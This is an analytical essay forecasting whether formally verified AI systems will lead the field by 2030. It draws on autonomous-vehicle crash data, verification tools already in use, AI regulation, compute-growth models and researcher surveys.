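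Waymo chose the benchmark, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion after examining an earlier 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report.

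Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025, has a much shorter record. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing nearly four times as often as human drivers.

| Record | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | About 185 | 1.5 million | Crashes with an injury |
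| Waymo, in the IIHS study | 50 million | 64 | 780,000 | Crashes likely to need a police report |
| Tesla robotaxis, to January 2026 | 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | All crashes reported to the federal regulator |

The last column makes the rows hard to compare. If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were also serious enough for a police report, that would be about three, or one every 260,000 miles. That would still be worse than Waymo's rate, but three crashes are far too few to establish a rate. Tesla's cars also had an employee on board for much of that period.

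Later reports don't settle the matter. In June, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* counted 18 incidents and attributed the recent lull in crashes to a small and shrinking active fleet. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found only two incidents between mid-June and mid-July, and in both a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla. Tesla then launched its purpose-built Cybercab, which crashed eight times in two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four crashes during driverless service happened at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver aboard.

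Tesla has far more data from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version it sells to car owners, but a human driver is supposed to step in when needed. Tesla says drivers using this version have nine times fewer major collisions. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to the regulator about serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety claims. Redactions also limit what the public can learn from the federal records (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts 414 non-highway crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. Total miles also grew, and the share driven on city streets rose from 36% to 42%, so the raw count overstates any decline in safety.

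Mobileye's chips are in more than 200 million cars, but nearly all of those cars have human drivers, so we can learn little from their crashes about how a driverless car would perform under RSS.

Waymo, which kept explicit structure, therefore has the better record, but the comparison can't show that the structure is the reason. Waymo also has more kinds of sensor, detailed maps and many more years of testing. A fair experiment would remove the onboard checks from Waymo's cars or give Tesla's network laser scanners, but nobody has published either. Waymo's shift towards learned driving suggests that learning works better than hand-written rules in driving, as it did in Go. Waymo has kept structure that makes the learned part's decisions easier to check.

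### Proof or mileage?

Waymo says its cars undergo "a formal safety review" before deployment, using "formal" in its everyday sense rather than the mathematical one. The company judges readiness against written acceptance criteria, and most of the public evidence that its cars are safe comes from the miles they have driven.

Mobileye's founders argued in the RSS paper that mileage could never be enough to prove a car safe. They calculated that a company would have to drive a car for about 30 billion miles to show that it causes fewer than one death per billion hours, and start again after each change to the software. But their target death rate was far lower than that of human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car's death rate is no higher than that of US drivers.

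That distance seemed impractical at the time, but Waymo has now driven about that far. It had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, according to its safety hub, so it added about as many miles in three months as the whole IIHS study covered. RAND's threshold doesn't strictly apply, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles. The software also changed many times over those miles. But the mileage argument against testing is much weaker than it was in 2017, at least for a company that can afford a fleet this large.

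A system with an excellent average record can still clearly break the rules. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, about 20 times in Austin alone by the school district's count. *ODI Resume* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA hasn't yet ruled on the petition.

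A gatekeeper should help most in these cases, because both rules are short and exact. A check on speed would take a few lines of code, but the gatekeeper would still need a network or a map to determine whether the school zone is active or whether the yellow shape ahead is a bus with its stop sign out.

### Who would pay for more proof

Insurers could reward verification with lower premiums, but so far they have relied on claims data, which is more convenient. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo is now working with Allianz Partners on insurance and safety research for its expansion into London and Munich. Insurers with a long claims history have little need for formal proof, but it should be more valuable to them for rare disasters, where there are hardly any claims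 to learn from.

Liability law is getting stricter. From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new product-liability directive that explicitly covers software. When a case is too technical for an injured person to prove a defect, a court may presume that the product was defective if that is likely. A manufacturer could answer with a formal proof about its software, but only if the accident involved a property that the proof covers.

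Buyers have the most direct influence over whether a system is verified, as the Paris metro shows. Governments can also ask for verification through the Common Criteria, an existing international scheme for evaluating secure products. Its highest level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. Very few products have reached that level, mostly because few customers insist on it.

AI-aided hacking could strengthen the financial case for verification. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company £10 million, has a 1% chance of happening each year, and would be half as likely if the company's most exposed code were verified. Verification is then worth £50,000 a year. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 5%, verification is worth £250,000 a year, and provers are also getting cheaper. ARIA is making a similar bet with its £59 million programme, described in *Funded projects*. Halving the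 risk is the optimistic assumption in my example, because many intruders get in with a stolen password or through a badly configured server, and proofs about code don't stop them.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and to document how they manage risks. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to simplifying some of the rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so the recent pressure on lawmakers has been towards lighter duties.

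The EU has a code of practice for the most capable general models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign to people: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance in this code is an organisational role that doesn't require formal proofs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require proofs either.

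The British government also uses the word broadly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. The department counted over 524 AI assurance companies in Britain, which together contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and thinks that contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. If it does, most of the growth may well go to audits and evaluations.

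Regulators do sometimes write exact specifications without asking for proofs. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping says when a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it. It must do so if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 10, that is about 1.2 seconds. A verifier could use this formula directly, but manufacturers win approval through documents, audits and test drives. The hard part for a proof would again be everything between the camera and the number v.

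### How narrow is "narrow"?

Verified systems do narrow jobs, but too many people use them to call them a niche. Google's Chrome browser uses arithmetic routines with machine-checked proofs to set up encrypted connections, so billions of people use verified code. Amazon's cloud service has an automated reasoning tool that checks whether customers' access rules expose their data, and in 2022 its engineers reported a billion solver queries a day.

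Linux lets developers run programs inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system, through a mechanism called eBPF. A checker first examines every path through the program and rejects it if it can't establish that the program will finish and stay within its own memory. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, and developers accept having to rewrite them. eBPF is on Android phones and in most large data centres.

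All three components check or guarantee something short and exact, such as a multiplication or a memory limit, but none of them checks whether the larger system does what its users want. The components themselves also need checking. Security researchers have taken over Linux machines by exploiting mistakes in the eBPF checker, which was ordinary hand-written code that nobody had proved correct.

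## Turning the record into probabilities

People first used exact rules in games, mathematics, vision and language, and later used learning to do part of what the rules had done. How much they handed over to learning differs a great deal among the four fields.

### The four domains side by side

| Domain | Symbolic at the start | What learning replaced | Exact parts at the frontier now | What they guarantee |
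|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Rules, search and a hand-written evaluation | The evaluation | Rules and tree search | Every move is legal, but not that it is good |
| Theorem proving | Logic, deduction rules and proof search | The choice of steps, and often the whole search | The proof checker | The theorem follows, as stated |
| Vision | Hand-designed features, and programs run on tables of objects | The features and most of the programs | Tools for cropping and zooming | Nothing about what is in the picture |
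| Language | Grammar rules, axioms and solvers | Grammar, common sense and most short reasoning | A code interpreter and a command line | The code ran as written, but not that it was the right code |

Theorem proving produced its most famous result so far in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus (2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*) doubts that current AI could have done it alone, pointing out that Alpöge guided the work for months. The credit therefore goes to a mathematician, a model and a checker working together.

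The three counting rules give very different scores for the same table.

| Domain | Strict rule (hand-built knowledge still helps) | Middle rule (top performance needs an exact part) | Loose rule (any exact tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem proving | No | No | Yes |
| Vision | No | No | Yes |
| Language | No | Yes, for coding agents | Yes |
| **Successes** | **0** | **2** | **4** |

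Two of these entries are debatable. Games might pass the strict rule because of the chess knowledge left in Stockfish's search. Theorem proving fails the middle rule because general models now get full marks at the olympiad without a checker, but research mathematics may be different. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI didn't disclose how its model produced the October manuscripts. They would count as a success only if Lean sent errors back to the model many times along the way, but Lean may have just checked the finished proofs.

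Theorem proving has by far the best guarantee of the four but fails the middle rule. Games pass it with almost no guarantee about the quality of play, so a long run of hybrid successes would not show that AI is becoming verifiable.

### What four cases can support

Laplace's rule is a simple way to estimate a success rate from a few cases. It assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. After s successes in n cases, the estimate is

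(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With four cases, zero successes under the strict rule give 17%, two under the middle rule give 50%, and four under the loose rule give 83%. The estimates differ only because the definition of success changes; the systems and their results are the same in all three calculations. Counting debatable entries as successes would also change the estimates. Stockfish's pruning rules would double the strict estimate to 33%, and Lean in research mathematics would raise the middle one to 67%.

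Even with an agreed definition, four cases provide little evidence. Under the assumptions of Laplace's rule, two successes in four give a 90% chance that the true rate is between 19% and 81%.

The cases are also related. AlphaProof reused AlphaZero's training loop, and the same general models now write proofs, interpret photographs and fix software. A standard correction for related cases is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

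where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, four cases carry the weight of 1.6. Putting that into Laplace's rule is crude, but it shows the direction: the strict estimate rises from 17% to 28% and the loose one falls from 83% to 72%. Both move towards 50%, the rule's answer when there is no evidence at all.

The four domains are also not a random sample. They are well known partly because researchers built famous hybrids in them. Choosing different domains could support almost any estimate. Adding machine translation and photograph labelling, both clear losses for hybrids, would lower the middle estimate to 38%. Also adding route planning and electricity grids, where exact methods are needed alongside learned forecasts, would bring it back to 50%.

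The biggest problem is that none of the four domains is an example of outcome (a), an assurance-oriented general system at the frontier, because nobody has built one. The record is evidence about whether frontier systems keep their exact parts, so a forecast of outcome (a) has to rest mostly on what such a system would cost and what it could cover.

### How far behind would a verified system be?

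Suppose verification multiplies the compute (computing power) needed for a task by k, and the compute a developer can use grows g-fold each year. A verified system can match today's unverified one once growth has made up the difference. If that takes t years, then

gᵗ = k, so t = ln k / ln g

Several values for g are reasonable. In *Data Insights*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

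| Measure of growth | g | Lag if k = 2 | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 2.5 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Total chip capacity | 3.3 | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |

The choice of k matters more than the choice of g, and nobody has published a value of k for a general AI system. For narrow tasks, k varies enormously. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and putting the answer into Lean took another 17, so k was about 1.2 in elapsed time, which corresponds to a lag of six to ten weeks. Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs per certificate, so it belongs in the last column.

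Six months is a sensible limit on how far a developer could lag and still be among the top three. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of general capability, five points above the previous record. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model only a year earlier, scored 154. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight model is six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and people already regard such models as behind the frontier. Solving the formula for k with a six-month lag gives 1.6 at the growth rate of chip sales and 2.1 at that of agent capacity. An assurance-oriented system could therefore use roughly twice as much compute and stay competitive, but not ten times as much.

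The model generously assumes that the developer of the verified system has as much compute as its rivals and that proof search runs as well on new chips as neural networks do, although AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine ran much less efficiently on graphics processors. It also assumes that k stays the same as AI improves. If verification instead starts out needing ten times the compute and that multiple grows by half each year, k reaches about 51 after four years, and the lag at the growth rate of chip sales lengthens from 2.5 years to 4.3.

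It also assumes that developers have spare compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. A company that spends half of its compute on verification has to take that compute from paying customers or research.

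A 2.5-year lag also leaves a system further behind in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so the gap is nearly twice as large as it would have been at the old pace.

A more hopeful calculation assumes that verification gets cheaper as fast as language models have. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, the lag for k = 10 would be between four months and just over a year. Such a fast decline isn't far-fetched for software and mathematics, because provers are improving quickly.

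Hybrids would also look better if compute became scarce. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of a contest that limits hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $1 per puzzle, so the cheaper method doesn't lead as long as customers will pay that price.

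### The gap that compute can't close

In the formula, enough growth makes up for any finite k. But a task without a formal specification has no k, because the verifier has nothing to check, no matter how much compute it gets.

Suppose somebody can specify a share w of the work customers want. If the gatekeeper blocks everything else and the fallback is to do nothing, the system can deliver at most a share w of an unverified rival's value. If w is 40%, that limit would still be 40% after ten more years of chip growth. If the gatekeeper lets the rest through, the system keeps its value, but the guarantee no longer covers general use and outcome (a) fails.

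Nobody has measured w. It is probably high for translating code between programming languages and close to zero for advising someone on a divorce. AI can raise it by drafting specifications, but a person still has to judge whether a draft matches what people want, and faster chips don't speed up that judgment. This is the strongest reason for a low probability of outcome (a), since it applies even if verification requires almost no resources.

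### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known survey on whether scaling will be enough is AAAI (2025), the poll of AI researchers behind the Scientific American story. Of its 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

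A little over half of the respondents also answered questions about reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that at least 50% of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 24.8% thought that at least 75% would.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the same coding agent could confirm or refute the majority view, depending on what is measured. It is almost entirely neural by computation but may be mostly symbolic by lines of code, since the interpreter and operating system it uses are huge programs written by people. Only 37.4% of those who answered thought a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning, although 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important. Many of these researchers evidently expected symbolic methods to be useful without expecting proofs.

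Barnett asked a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* When 267 people had answered, the median forecast was 95% and the mean 84.8%. This forecast and the AAAI result could both be right, although they look opposed. An AGI built like AlphaProof, with a deep network at its centre and an exact checker around it, would fit the majority view in both groups.

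Neither group forecast verifiability. AAAI published its survey in March 2025, four months before general models reached gold-medal level at the olympiad without a proof checker. Some respondents may have changed their minds since.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions that people made in advance are a better test of each camp than explanations they gave afterwards.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
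|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019: methods that use more computation will beat built-in human knowledge | Right about evaluation in Go and chess. Search survived, as his essay allows |
| Defenders of scaling, on Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero: bigger, simpler systems will make planners and filters unnecessary | Partly right. Models plan well alone, but the best coding agents depend on exact tools |
| Kambhampati: language models can't plan by themselves or reliably check their own plans | Wrong about planning. An exact validator is still the only sure way to spot a bad plan |
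| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI still won't be able to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close to failing three years early, after Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups |
| Researchers cited in *Provably Safe AI*, 2024: PhD-level theorem proving in about two years | Right, perhaps too cautious |
| The hopeful scenario in the same document: AI rewrites the world's software with proofs in 2025 | Did not happen. The largest effort so far covered 123 libraries in 2026 |

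Advocates of hybrids were right that exact tools would stay useful, but they underestimated how much reasoning a network could learn to do without them. Defenders of scaling made roughly the reverse mistake, underestimating how useful the tools would remain. Advocates of verification correctly expected provers to become powerful, but they were too optimistic about how soon anyone would put proofs to use, as with the unpickable lock.

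The table contains some of the most quotable predictions, so it can't show which side forecasts better in general. It does suggest that proofs arrive early and that changes in what people build take longer. Outcome (b) needs a modest change in what people build, while outcome (a) needs an enormous one by the end of 2030.

### If AI research speeds up

The years until then may be unusual. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

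Their main evidence is an estimate from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR put Anthropic's current rate of progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR would not be surprised if the current rate were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The same calculation would then put AI's contribution between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. A figure near the bottom of that range would be much weaker evidence for such early dates.

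This group's forecasts change a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, had instead predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's dates deserve some weight, but a plan should not depend on their being exactly right or exactly wrong.

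If they are right, a new architecture has about a year before AI takes over AI research. That is shorter than the lag for k = 10 at any growth rate in the table, so developers would enter the fastest period of progress with the designs they already have.

Automated researchers could then speed up verification as well. A million of them might write world models, look for missing rules and build better provers, work that today lacks people and money. But they would also improve unverified systems, and a company in a race would probably assign most of them to that. Specifications would still need human judgement about what people want, and people would have to decide how far to trust world models written by unverified AI systems.

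A deliberate slowdown would help outcome (a) more. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If an agreement froze the capability of unverified systems while compute kept growing, a verified system with k = 10 could catch up in 1.5 to 2.5 years instead of staying permanently behind, but only on tasks that somebody can specify.

### Probabilities for the end of 2030

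The ranges below are judgements, and no formula produces them.

| Outcome | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A leading general system is itself assurance-oriented | 2% | 1–4% |
| (b) End-to-end models lead, and verifiers routinely check a stated class of their output | 84% | 72–91% |
| (c) Verified systems survive only in narrow, high-stakes fields | 14% | 8–24% |

Outcome (a) requires several unlikely things. A leading developer would have to commit to such an architecture in time (perhaps 20%). Its world model, specification and gatekeeper would then have to cover general use (20%), the system would have to stay in the top three (50%), and outsiders would have to be able to rerun the checks (60%). Multiplying these gives 1.2%. Raising the first two to 35% each gives 3.7%. A central estimate of 2% leaves some room for a treaty or a surprise from automated research.

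The evidence against (a) comes from more than one domain. MuZero played superbly without a readable world model, a leading advocate of guaranteed-safe designs doesn't expect them to cover chatbots, and ARIA moved away from the gatekeeper. Reports that proofs are easy to produce barely raise the probability of (a), because the missing pieces are the world model and the specification.

The important evidence for (b) is how quickly proofs have become cheap, first in mathematics and then in software. If AI companies train their models on verification tasks, as ARIA expects, they will already have done most of the work needed to sell proofs. There is about a 90% chance that at least one of the top three offers such a service, and about a 95% chance that the service meets the definition. Together with the small chance of (a), that gives 84%.

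Most of the 14% for (c) comes from near misses rather than from a collapse of verification. Companies might use proofs heavily in training and for their own security while selling customers only tested code. They might check for crashes but not for correct results, or verify customers' code without documenting it. Models could also become so reliable that few customers would wait for a proof. This last outcome is believable because Waymo won over insurers with mileage, but rising cyberattacks make it less likely.

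These observations would change the estimates most:

| Observation | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| A top-three developer starts selling code that routinely comes with a proof of what it does | (b) rises to about 97% |
| No top-three developer offers anything of the kind by the end of 2028 | (b) falls to about 60% and (c) rises to nearly 40% |
| AI writes a world model of a working hospital ward or supply chain, and a year of testing by outsiders finds no important omission | (a) rises to about 6% |
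| Someone runs a leading agent with and without a gatekeeper on ordinary office work, and the gatekeeper blocks few good actions and no more than doubles the compute | (a) rises to about 10% |
| A law or treaty forbids unverified systems above a set level of capability | (a) rises to about 15% |

The gatekeeper experiment is the easiest way to learn something new about (a). It would measure k and the share of blocked actions, and trying to write its specification would give a first estimate of w. Proving another famous theorem in Lean would change the estimates very little, even if the proof ran to a billion lines, because mathematicians would already have written down the statement to be proved.
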